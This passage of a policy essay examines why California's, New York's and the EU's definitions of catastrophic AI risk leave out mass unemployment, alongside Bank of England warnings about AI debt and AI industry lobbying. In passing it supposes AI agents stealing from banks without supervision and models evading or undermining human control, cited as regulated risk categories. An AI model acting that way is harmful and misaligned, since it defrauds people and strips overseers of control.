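The EU's AI Act uses a broader concept, "systemic risk", for dangers specific to the most capable general-purpose models. These dangers must be able to spread widely and have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through effects on health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole. The act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage, and does not require the harm to come from a single incident.

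The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) turns this definition into a procedure for general-purpose AI (GPAI). In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter call the code a "voluntary tool" for complying with the act. Companies that sign must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also identify other risks from their model and decide which are systemic. An appendix lists examples to consider, including risks to "economic security" and risks from concentration of power.

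A company should consider economic security, but it isn't one of the four compulsory risks. The term could easily include mass unemployment, but in EU trade policy it usually means protecting supply chains and key technologies from hostile countries. A company could therefore discuss its dependence on Taiwanese chips under that heading without mentioning jobs.

### A million layoffs

Suppose employers dismiss a million people over two years because AI can do their work, and nobody disputes the cause. If each person loses $50,000 in wages, the total is $50 billion, which is 50 times the dollar threshold in California's and New York's laws.

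| Condition | California and New York (as amended) | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | No figure |
| Money | More than $1 billion in property | No figure |
| Single incident | Required | Not required |
| Cause | Weapons help, unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or evading control | The capabilities of the most advanced models |
| A million layoffs | Do not qualify | Could qualify if the company decides so |

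The layoffs might well cause over 50 deaths. In "Job Displacement and Mortality" (2009), the economists Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter found that death rates among long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania rose by 50 to 100 percent in the year after they lost their jobs. Around 4,000 of every million working-age Americans die in an ordinary year, so an increase of little more than 1 percent would mean over 50 extra deaths per million.

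Lost wages are harder to count as lost property. Both state laws define property as "tangible or intangible property", but courts do not usually treat the future pay of at-will workers as something they already own. Most Americans work at will, meaning their employer can dismiss them at any time. The layoffs also do not meet the requirement of a single incident, because thousands of managers made separate decisions over two years.

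The law would not apply even if one employer dismissed a million people on the same morning and a court accepted their wages as property. The dismissals would not be on the list of qualifying events, because the model would have done the work the employer paid for without helping with a weapon, committing a crime or escaping anyone's control. An AI agent that stole $1.1 billion from banks without supervision would qualify, although the economic harm would be much smaller. New York's original definition would have led to the same result, because it too was limited to weapons and to conduct by a model that would be a crime if a person did it.

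If the layoffs happened in Europe, the outcome would depend on the company's judgement when listing its risks. A million jobs is about half a percent of EU employment, which one company might call a significant impact on the market and another ordinary turnover. A company that accepted the risk as systemic would have to reduce it to an acceptable level, which is the purpose of the safety framework each signatory must adopt, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The code's safeguards, which include filtering training data and restricting access to a model, are designed to prevent misuse and would do little about customers who lawfully use a model to save on wages.

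### Company safety frameworks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had written their own safety frameworks before either state passed its law. The companies revise these frameworks often, and Anthropic dropped its best-known pledge in 2026. But the 2025 versions show what the companies were tracking when the states chose their definitions.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The dollar threshold is at least 200 times California's, and four million layoffs would reach it at a loss of $50,000 each. But OpenAI tracks a capability only if the possible harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Mass unemployment would probably fail the last test, since it builds up over months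 or years and governments can pay people benefits. The categories OpenAI tracked were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

Anthropic used almost the same figures in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, and added that an AI model must have caused the damage directly. By 2025 the policy had formal thresholds for weapons and for AI research, and Anthropic was monitoring its models' hacking abilities. One of the research thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. A few weeks after Anthropic adopted it, Dario Amodei gave Axios his warning about entry-level jobs. But the policy treated an automated junior researcher as a sign that AI development might accelerate dangerously, and had no threshold for effects on junior employees elsewhere. Anthropic's later proposals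 on unemployment are separate from its safety policy.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 covered weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, the automation of AI research, and models that might undermine human control. None of the three companies tracked a capability for its effect on employment, wages or markets, even though two of them had counted economic damage as a form of catastrophe. A dollar threshold is therefore weak evidence that a company is monitoring the economy, and in practice these companies would use it to count the money lost in a cyberattack.

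An earlier study found a similar gap in the rules that AI companies set for their customers. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compared 16 policies from nine AI developers with eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China. The researchers read every line and identified 314 specific risks, which they grouped into 45 categories. No company policy covered one of these categories, disempowering workers. The category came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which warned against using AI in ways that worsen job quality, encourage undue surveillance of workers or cause "harmful labor-force disruptions". None of the other government policies in the study covered those risks. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

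The finding is less damning than it sounds because the study examined acceptable-use policies, which tell customers what they may not do, and deliberately left out safety frameworks. A company that sells software for automating office work is unlikely to forbid customers to use it for that purpose. It could reasonably ban some uses that harm workers, such as intrusive surveillance, but the researchers found that none did.

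### Who sought the wording

The best evidence about California's wording is *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 11 September 2025. According to the analysis, the bill had been "narrowed in several significant ways" to address opponents' concerns, including by excluding lost share value. Legislators also dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million.

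The analysis does not identify who asked to exclude share values. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, an industry group, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed it unless legislators amended it further. In the published part of their joint letter, they object to the focus on large developers, the protection of trade secrets, the whistleblower rules and the penalties, but do not mention share values or jobs. Not every change favoured industry, since legislators later halved the threshold of more than 100 deaths given in an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

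There is no sign that anyone removed job loss from the bill. The September analysis lists "labor market disruption" among the systemic risks in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence by nearly 100 experts, so the committee's staff knew about the risk, but the bill dealt with others. Economic Security California Action was one of the bill's three sponsors, and its supporters included the California Federation of Labor Unions. These groups may have wanted broader coverage, but the analysis records no such request. Without a proposal that somebody blocked, the omission is weak evidence of a non-decision.

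Industry had a clearer influence through its existing practices. SB 53 states that the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks, then makes such frameworks compulsory. Anthropic, which supported the bill, wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other companies already followed. By building on those frameworks, legislators also adopted many of the same concerns, so a risk missing from companies' voluntary documents was likely to be missing from the law. This need not be regulatory capture, since many independent safety groups worried about the same dangers and supported the bill too.

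### Federal documents and expert rankings

The same priorities appear in federal policy. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal documents on AI whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026, including bills that never passed. It used existing scores from the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for how well each document covered 24 risks. Coverage of a risk was rated "good" if the document described specific measures against it, usually in a paragraph or more.

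| Risk | Documents mentioning it | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Inequality and declining job quality | 36 | 7 |
| Concentration of power and unfair sharing of benefits | 21 | 1 |
| Loss of value for human work and creativity | 16 | 0 |

Only about 5 percent of the documents mentioned inequality and job quality, and 1 percent covered them well. Hung and colleagues suggest that coverage tends to be thin where harm is indirect or cumulative, or where nobody is clearly responsible. They warn against treating these figures as proof that government neglects the risks. The archive generally omits laws that apply to everyone, such as ordinary unemployment insurance. A minor bill counts as much as a major executive order, and the cutoff date excludes the proposals that Kelly, Wyden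 and others made later in 2026.

In the Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts put the chance of catastrophe, assuming pragmatic precautions, at 11 percent for inequality and unemployment, almost the same as the 12 percent for weapons and cyberattacks. Federal documents, however, gave good coverage to weapons and cyberattacks about seven times as often as to inequality and unemployment.

A difference of one percentage point means little in this survey. The experts rated only risks they knew about, so different people assessed unemployment and weapons, and the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. All 24 risks scored above 5 percent even with precautions, which may reflect worried respondents or a low threshold. Saeri and colleagues note that people may more easily picture a security disaster crossing a fixed threshold than a gradual social change doing so. The survey is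 better evidence that experts take economic harm seriously than that economic harm is exactly as likely as a cyber catastrophe.

### Attributable incidents and gradual harm

There are good reasons to define catastrophe narrowly. A developer can test whether its model gives useful instructions for making a pathogen, and can block them, but it cannot easily find out which of its customers' layoffs the model caused, since even the employers may not know. A 15-day reporting deadline works only if somebody can discover the event on a particular day, and a court imposing a penalty needs to know who did what. If SB 53 covered unemployment, companies could spend years disputing how many layoffs their models caused, and the duties concerning weapons might also become harder to enforce.

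California's experts also advised legislators to concentrate on "marginal risk", meaning dangers that go beyond those of earlier technologies. According to the committee's analysis, each of SB 53's three events involves something that used to require expert knowledge. Job loss from machinery, however, is centuries old, and governments already have policies for it. This argument for leaving out job loss is weaker if AI, unlike earlier machines, can also do most of the new jobs that appear as old ones are lost.

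Saeri and colleagues consider inequality and concentrated power serious risks, but agree that safeguards built into models cannot resolve them. They assign these risks to competition policy, labour protections and government rather than to developers' safety teams. On this view, SB 53 is the wrong law for addressing unemployment.

California's emergency office will receive regular summaries of the risk that a model escapes control, but no agency receives anything comparable about jobs, and federal bills to collect such data have not passed. Legislators will probably think more about the danger they hear about regularly. The word "catastrophic" makes this imbalance worse, because a company can truthfully report that it found no catastrophic risk in a model that it expects to put a million people out of work.

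The case for a narrow definition is strongest for incident reports and penalties, which require a date and a culprit, and weaker for risk assessments. Companies already publish estimates of what their models might do, and they could estimate which occupations a model could take over without proving that it had caused any particular layoff. The experts who advised California justified disclosure partly by pointing to tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about lung cancer. AI companies likewise know more than anyone else about which tasks their customers are automating. Anthropic voluntarily publishes some of this information. A state could require it from every large developer without changing its definition of a catastrophe.

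## Central banks, legislators and the risk of an AI-driven financial crisis

Since the 2008 financial crisis, officials in many countries have been responsible for watching for a stock market crash, although a crash does not meet California's or New York's definition of a catastrophic risk. In Britain, this is the job of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which publishes a report on financial stability twice a year. Between April 2025 and November 2026, the FPC's main concern about AI shifted from how banks use it to how AI companies pay for it.

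### Two routes to a crisis

A crisis could start with a fall in AI investment. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion to build a data centre, and a large cloud company agrees to rent it. If investors begin to doubt that the tenant will keep paying, the loans lose value. A fund that bought the loans partly with borrowed money must then repay its own lenders, so it sells whatever it can, including government bonds.

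Circular financing can increase the losses. If a chipmaker invests $5 billion in an AI developer and the developer spends the money on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker reports $5 billion of sales and its shares may rise. If the developer then fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer.

AI could also cause a crisis from inside banks and trading firms, even if data centres are profitable. When many firms use similar models, the models may all sell the same asset in response to the same news, and the falling price may lead them to sell more. Much simpler trading programs contributed to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within the hour. A failure at a shared supplier can also disrupt many firms at once. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, disrupted online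 banking at Lloyds and Halifax and many other services worldwide.

These dangers need different remedies. Requiring banks to hold more capital (money from shareholders that can absorb losses) would protect them from bad loans but not from software failures, which supervising software suppliers could help prevent.

### Warnings from April 2025 to July 2026

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) set out four concerns about AI within finance: its use in banks' and insurers' main decisions, its use in financial markets, dependence on AI suppliers, and cyberattacks. That October, the FPC first raised the possibility of a sharp fall in the prices of AI-related assets. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, describes these steps in a letter to Parliament (Breeden (2026), *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*).

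In its *Financial Stability Report* (2025), published in December, the Bank of England warned of a "sharp correction" and compared US share prices to those before the dotcom crash of 2000, according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*. The Bank also cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion in five years, with about half of the money coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. In November, the European Central Bank (ECB) had warned that high valuations in increasingly concentrated markets made sharp falls more likely.

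In April 2026, the FPC also warned that AI could ruin software companies, a fear that had contributed to falls in their share prices earlier in the year, including in February. Breeden explained that investors were also unsure what private credit funds' loans to these companies were worth. A fund that lent to both a software company and a data centre could therefore lose money whether AI succeeded or failed, though probably not on both loans at once.

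Two months later, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, drew attention to debt that does not appear in technology companies' own accounts. According to razomua.media's *Five Companies Spend a Trillion Dollars on AI*, it was less concerned about how much the companies were spending than about how they were financing it. The FPC made a similar point in July. *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence* (Taaffe-Maguire, 2026) reports that it also questioned when AI would raise productivity and by how much. Investors' borrowing to buy shares had meanwhile risen significantly since December, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026).

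### The report of November 2026

On 9 November, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey said that AI investment was helping the British economy but could threaten financial stability if profits arrived late or the public lost trust in AI, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability*. In the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, its Financial Policy Committee described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that it was connecting parts of the financial system that had been more separate.

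Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expected the largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. That is about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The total including chipmakers and data-centre operators is more than the British government borrows. The Bank expected AI companies to need even more financing in 2027, and thought their borrowing might already be raising interest rates for other borrowers.

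The hyperscalers (Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX) had more than $4 trillion in debts and other commitments, according to Faisal (2026) in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*. The total includes leases, agreed purchases and guarantees. Many of these will fall due over a long period, and some of the guarantees may never cost anything. Faisal notes that the total is not a loss. Most of these companies also have large profits from other businesses. The figure is better evidence of how much depends on AI revenue than of how much investors would lose if that revenue fell short of expectations.

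The Bank's main difficulty is that it cannot see exactly who would bear those losses. Many of the commitments belong to special purpose vehicles, separate companies whose borrowing is backed by a hyperscaler's lease or guarantee. Investors may not be able to tell from a hyperscaler's balance sheet how much it would owe if several projects failed together. Governments would also find it harder to respond than in earlier crises because their debts have risen.

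The week before, companies on the Nasdaq had lost more than $4 trillion in market value, though prices then partly recovered. Hedge funds made the fall worse by cutting their borrowing, but the Bank saw only limited effects on other markets. This is somewhat reassuring about falls in share prices, but less so about AI debt, because shareholders can lose trillions of dollars without any company missing a payment.

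The FPC had also become more worried about AI inside finance. In April, Breeden wrote that financial firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but that this might change quickly. By November, AI agents and freely downloadable models had improved, and recent incidents had shown how hard agents could be to control. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found outside suppliers' AI in more than half of the systems that matter most to firms. This figure covers suppliers in general, so it doesn't show whether most firms use the same few, which would make a crisis more likely.

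### The IMF and the US Federal Reserve

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) was calmer at first. In October 2025, its chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, compared the AI boom to the dotcom boom but thought a crash was unlikely to cause a systemic crisis. He reasoned that companies had paid for AI mostly with their own money, so a crash would hurt shareholders but not necessarily endanger banks. In January 2026, the IMF estimated that a moderate fall in AI share prices, along with tighter credit, could slow global growth by about 0.4 percentage points.

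Gourinchas's reassurance depended on companies using little debt, but the Bank of England's figures show that their borrowing was growing quickly. The IMF had already warned about the other route to a crisis, AI-driven trading, in October 2024. It said that AI could make trading faster and markets more volatile under stress, and recommended that exchanges review the rules for halting trading.

The US Federal Reserve includes AI in a broader review of financial risks. For its November 2025 stability report, it asked investors, analysts and academics which shocks worried them, and about 30 percent mentioned a change in sentiment towards AI. The survey did not estimate how likely a crash was. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in May, uses the same general framework as earlier editions, which covers asset prices, borrowing by businesses and households, borrowing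 within the financial sector, and the risk that lenders suddenly withdraw their money. A fall in AI investment could affect all four, but an outage at an AI supplier does not fit as neatly into any of them.

No law requires the Federal Reserve to publish this report, which it began in 2018. Congress does require an annual report from the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the main US financial regulators, but a new administration can change what that report emphasises. In 2023, the council described AI as an emerging vulnerability for the first time. In December 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, its chairman, announced that the council would put more emphasis on economic growth and set up a working group to look for ways AI could strengthen the financial system and to monitor the risks.

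### The UK Treasury Committee

The UK House of Commons Treasury Committee opened an inquiry into AI in financial services on 3 February 2025, before the FPC published its four concerns, and reported on 20 January 2026, according to UK Parliament's *AI in financial services* (2025). Members from several parties accused the regulators of taking a "wait and see" approach that left consumers and markets exposed.

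The lawmakers made three main demands. The Bank and the FCA should run AI-specific stress tests to estimate how firms would cope with a sudden shock caused by automated systems. The FCA should explain by the end of 2026 how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what it expects of senior managers (BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say*). By the same date, the Treasury should designate the major AI and cloud companies as "critical third parties", which would let regulators supervise their services to financial firms.

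The Treasury, the Bank and the FCA all rejected the "wait and see" charge in replies that the committee published in April (Financial Institutions News, *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*, 2026). They argued that existing rules covered AI. The FCA, for example, cited its general duty on firms to treat consumers well and its rules for senior managers (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026). When asked about stress tests in the House of Lords, Livermore began with the government's ambition to make the UK "a global leader in AI" (*Financial Services*, 2026). Chueri and Törnberg found a similar preference for promoting AI among governing parties in many countries.

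Breeden's reply on stress tests was more detailed, but it did not promise the kind of test the committee wanted. The Bank was working through scenarios for AI investment and adoption, which would inform its broader tests, and was adding AI to exercises on cyberattacks and outages. It was also working with other countries on simulations of AI agents that trade, to find out when they would all sell together. These methods may be more useful than a single test, since nobody knows which AI shock to prepare for. But a conventional stress test puts more pressure on banks than internal scenarios do, because the public can compare the results and a bank that does badly may have to raise capital.

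Meg Hillier, who chairs the committee, was only partly satisfied. Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks* quotes her as saying the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent".

### Supervision of cloud companies

The demand about suppliers led to a binding measure on 10 July 2026, when the Treasury designated the British or European businesses of Microsoft, Google Cloud, AWS and Oracle as the first critical third parties under the regime, with effect from 13 July. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*, reports that more than 65 percent of UK organisations depend on these four companies. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reports that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November.

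Regulators can now demand information from these companies, assess how well they would recover from a failure, and set rules for them. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* explains that the powers apply only to important services for the financial sector, and that banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers. The committee had asked for AI companies to be included as well as cloud companies, but none of the nine is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Many firms reach AI models through Microsoft, Google or Amazon, which narrows the gap. But supervision of those cloud services does not necessarily cover the behaviour of another company's model, and a bank may also buy directly from the developer.

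It is hard to say how much the committee contributed, because its report and deadline may have sped up a measure that was coming anyway. Parliament created the powers in 2023, and regulators published the detailed rules in November 2024. The AWS fault in October 2025 showed the public what the powers were for, and Hillier asked ministers why they had not designated Amazon. EU regulators designated 19 technology companies under a similar law that November (Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025)). By December, British officials were already gathering evidence for their own decisions. The case fits Kingdon's theory fairly well, because a visible problem and political pressure arose when a remedy was already in law.

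### The dispute over a federal backstop

The public argument about AI debt in the United States started on 5 November 2025, when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, mentioned a federal "backstop" for the company's financing at a *Wall Street Journal* conference. A backstop is a promise to cover losses if a borrower cannot pay. Friar said OpenAI wanted help from banks, private equity and perhaps government. By then, the company had agreed to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years, many times its annual revenue.

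Such a promise can be valuable even if the government never pays anything. If it cut the interest rate on $100 billion of debt by two percentage points, the borrower would save $2 billion a year, while taxpayers bore the risk of default. Supporters of federal help could argue that data centres are strategic infrastructure and that China's government supports its own companies. Opponents could reply that lenders who expect a rescue will finance projects they would otherwise refuse, making a crash more likely.

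Friar withdrew the remark within hours. Sam Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout, reasoning that if one leading AI company failed, others would take its place. Journalists then pointed to a 27 October letter in which OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, and to offer grants or loan guarantees to manufacturers of data-centre equipment. Altman said that helping American manufacturing was different from rescuing OpenAI. It is different, although the tax credits and cheaper equipment would also reduce OpenAI's costs.

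Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote letters asking the administration and OpenAI about plans for public support. As a member of the minority, she could not compel them to answer. Democrats won the Senate in November 2026, so Warren is in line to chair the committee, and as chair she could hold hearings on AI debt. The bills on AI and job loss that members of Congress introduced in 2025 and 2026 mostly deal with dangers other than a financial crisis.

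Sacks's argument applies to the failure of one company. If AI investment fell generally, lenders to several companies would lose money at once, and the government might rescue the lenders to protect everyone else. In 2008, Congress rejected a bank rescue on 29 September and passed a revised version four days later, after share prices plunged. Investors know this history, so they may not believe a government promise not to help.

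### AI risk in share prices

If investors took the economic dangers of AI seriously, share prices might reflect them. Shen tested part of this idea in September 2026 with the *Wall Street Journal* articles described earlier. Four of the seven categories of AI risk in the MIT repository had enough matching coverage to produce a daily index: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. Each index rises when the newspaper publishes more on that category's topics.

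Shen then estimated each company's betas, which measure how strongly its shares moved with unexpected changes in each index, usually over three months of daily returns. Investors can protect themselves against a danger to one company by owning shares in many others, but not against a danger to most companies at once. According to standard theory, they therefore demand higher average returns for shares that do badly when such a danger grows. Shen tested whether companies with higher betas earned different returns in the following month.

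Only the misinformation index gave a reliable result. A portfolio that bought shares with high betas and sold shares with low ones earned 0.49 to 0.57 percent a month, or roughly 6 to 7 percent a year, after adjustment for other known influences. The result held in all 30 versions of a second test, which varied the period for measuring betas and the adjustments. Socioeconomic and environmental harm, the category that includes jobs and inequality, had no reliable effect.

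The word "misinformation" in the index's name is misleading. The index measures how much space went to one of the 18 topics that Shen's software found, and its highest points coincide with news about AI policy, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act and American executive orders. Shen interprets a rise as a sign that the rules for AI are becoming clearer, which would particularly matter to companies that invest heavily. The software matched the topic to misinformation only slightly more closely than to socioeconomic harm, at 36 percent against 34, so the index could almost as easily have been named after socioeconomic harm.

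The weak result for socioeconomic harm also does not show that investors are ignoring a possible crisis. That index combines ten topics, including jobs and data centres, which may push different companies' shares in opposite directions. The test also compares returns between companies, so it could not show whether the whole market was overpriced. The data end in December 2025, before most of the borrowing that worried the Bank of England in 2026.

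### What a duty to publish achieves

British law requires the Bank of England to present its stability reports to Parliament, according to the front matter of its July *Financial Stability Report* (2026). A week after that report appeared, the governor, Bailey, and three colleagues answered 75 numbered questions from the Treasury Committee (2026). Legislators did not need a crash or a campaign to question him. Downs expected interest in a problem to fade once people saw what a solution would cost, but a published report and a hearing bring this subject back every few months.

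However, the duty is to report on financial stability, not on AI specifically. The FPC kept returning to AI because its members thought the danger was growing, and they could drop it if they changed their minds. News coverage may also depend on events. The November report appeared days after a large fall in technology shares, which gave journalists another reason to write about it. Still, officials already have to publish an assessment of risks to financial stability, while nobody in Britain or the United States has a comparable duty to tell legislators twice a year whether AI might cause mass unemployment.

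The warnings about AI debt have not led to similarly binding limits. The FPC can require banks to hold an extra buffer of capital when it thinks risks are building up, and can release it in a crisis. In early November 2026, it reported a greater chance of several shocks at once but kept the buffer at 2 percent, according to Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026). A bank with £100 billion of relevant loans, adjusted for risk, must hold a £2 billion buffer, and raising the rate to 2.5 percent would have added £500 million.

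The Bank moved to loosen capital requirements even as it warned about AI. In December 2025, it issued a warning alongside the first reduction in capital requirements for British banks since the 2008 crisis (The Standard's *Bank of England sees greater financial risks from AI and lending*). In November 2026, it again paired a warning with measures to reduce requirements, and the review behind those measures could allow banks to lend £175 billion more, according to Radar Digital's *BoE warns about AI debt and proposes reducing capital requirements*.

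This may be consistent, because the Bank judged that British banks were well capitalised and that the main dangers came from abroad and from other parts of the financial system. Higher capital requirements could also have reduced lending to businesses unconnected with AI. The companies issuing the bonds are mostly American, and many of the buyers are investment funds outside the Bank's control. The Bank can make British banks better able to survive a fall in AI investment, but it cannot stop American hyperscalers from borrowing more.

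## AI industry lobbying and the fight over state AI laws

AI companies try to influence legislators by hiring lobbyists, proposing policies and paying for election campaigns. In the United States, they have fought hardest over preemption, meaning a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject. The two sides have rarely argued about jobs or public finances, but the outcome will help determine which governments may act on economic harm from AI and how much they will know about it.

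### Lobbying reports

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company that employs lobbyists in Washington must file a report every quarter. The report gives the company's total spending to the nearest $10,000, the subjects and bills its lobbyists worked on, the lobbyists' names, and the chambers and agencies they contacted. The company does not have to disclose which side it took, which officials its lobbyists met, or how much it spent on each subject. A company that reports $2 million and lists copyright, taxes and safety standards may have spent nearly all of the money on copyright.

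The act also leaves out many efforts to influence policy. People who spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying for a client need not register, so a company's chief executive can have dinner with the president without being listed as a lobbyist. The reports mostly omit advertising, grants to think tanks and campaigns in state legislatures.

*Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen (Tanglis and O’Grady, 2026), counts the federal lobbyists whose House of Representatives disclosure records mention AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres. There were 3,570 in 2025, or 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, up from 1,332, or 11 percent, in 2022. About 90 percent of the 2025 group had reports that mentioned AI itself.

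One such report was enough for a lobbyist to be counted, even if AI was one of thirty subjects on it. The American Hospital Association had 28 AI lobbyists by this measure, as many as the chipmaker Nvidia. The method can also miss people, such as a lobbyist for a data-centre company who wrote "energy infrastructure". The 26 percent therefore shows how widely AI has spread through Washington's lobbying business, but gives little indication of how many people work on it full time.

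Because one lobbyist may serve several clients, Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Of 6,110 pairings in 2025, 82 percent involved a corporation or a corporate trade group, and the rest involved unions, universities and advocacy groups. The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses of all kinds, had the most AI lobbyists (91), followed by Microsoft (63) and Meta (55). Software and services companies accounted for only about 29 percent of the corporate pairings. Many of the other clients would buy AI rather than sell it, and on some economic questions they have more at stake than the developers. For instance, a law that made employers report AI layoffs would burden retailers and banks more than it would burden OpenAI.

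OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) put the first-quarter total for 11 technology companies and their trade associations at $20 million.

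The totals do not fully agree. POGO's growth rate of 23 percent over the previous quarter implies that its three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter. But Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $3.17 million that quarter and that Anthropic spent more than Nvidia, which would put the combined total for all three below $5.2 million. Double counting is one possible reason. A company's total should already include its payments to outside lobbying firms, but those firms also file their own reports, so adding the two counts the same money twice.

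On any of these figures, lobbying costs the companies very little. At $7.5 million a quarter, three of the most valuable companies in the world would spend $30 million a year. Amodei's token tax might cost the industry $3 billion a year, a hundred times as much, so a company could find lobbying worth the money even if it expected to fail most of the time.

### Jobs and taxes in the reports

For the second quarter of 2026, Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) summarised what several companies had reported:

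| Company | Spending | Subjects named |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million | Online child safety, privacy, AI transparency, energy infrastructure |
| Anthropic | Nearly $2 million | Export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards, defence procurement, an Energy Department research programme, AI in health care |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | Copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, privacy |

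None of the three lists includes employment or taxation. Most of the subjects on them affect what the companies may sell and to whom. Anthropic had an urgent reason to lobby on export controls, because the Commerce Department imposed some on the company in June and its models went offline. Nvidia, which is not in the summary, is best known in Washington for opposing limits on its chip exports.

The lists are weak evidence that the companies never discussed jobs, because Axios selected the subjects and said there were others. The official categories can also mislead, because lobbyists choose from a fixed list of general subjects, one of which combines labour issues, antitrust and the workplace. Gold reported that AI companies began lobbying on antitrust in the third quarter, and they could have chosen the same category as a union lobbying on layoffs. A researcher would have to read the free-text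 descriptions to tell the difference.

OpenAI asked the White House in October 2025 for a data centre tax credit that would have reduced federal revenue, whereas the taxes in the companies' published plans for the economy would raise it.

### The companies' economic proposals

In April 2026, OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of ideas for sharing the gains from AI. It suggested creating a public wealth fund to give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth and shifting taxes from wages towards capital. It also proposed trials of a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, and benefits that would expand automatically if measures of job displacement passed a set level. Some of these ideas are close to what Bernie Sanders's staff had proposed six months earlier. In its June 2026 plan, which uses three levels of unemployment, Anthropic is more cautious about when new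 taxes would be needed but accepts that they might be.

Neither company is known to have lobbied much for these ideas. A cynic would conclude that the proposals are publicity. Supporting a wealth fund in a pamphlet costs a company nothing, and being generous in public may make legislators less inclined to impose something harsher.

There are less cynical explanations for this silence. Lobbyists usually work on bills that might pass, and no bill to compensate displaced workers has come near a vote. Anthropic's plan also calls for new revenue only if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels, so its silence while unemployment is at 4 percent is consistent with the plan. The new Congress will be a better test. If Ron Wyden schedules a vote on longer unemployment benefits, or Greg Casar's tax on AI gets a hearing, the companies will have to support the bill, oppose it or stay quiet. If they lobby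 on it, they will at least have to name it in their reports.

### The ten-year moratorium

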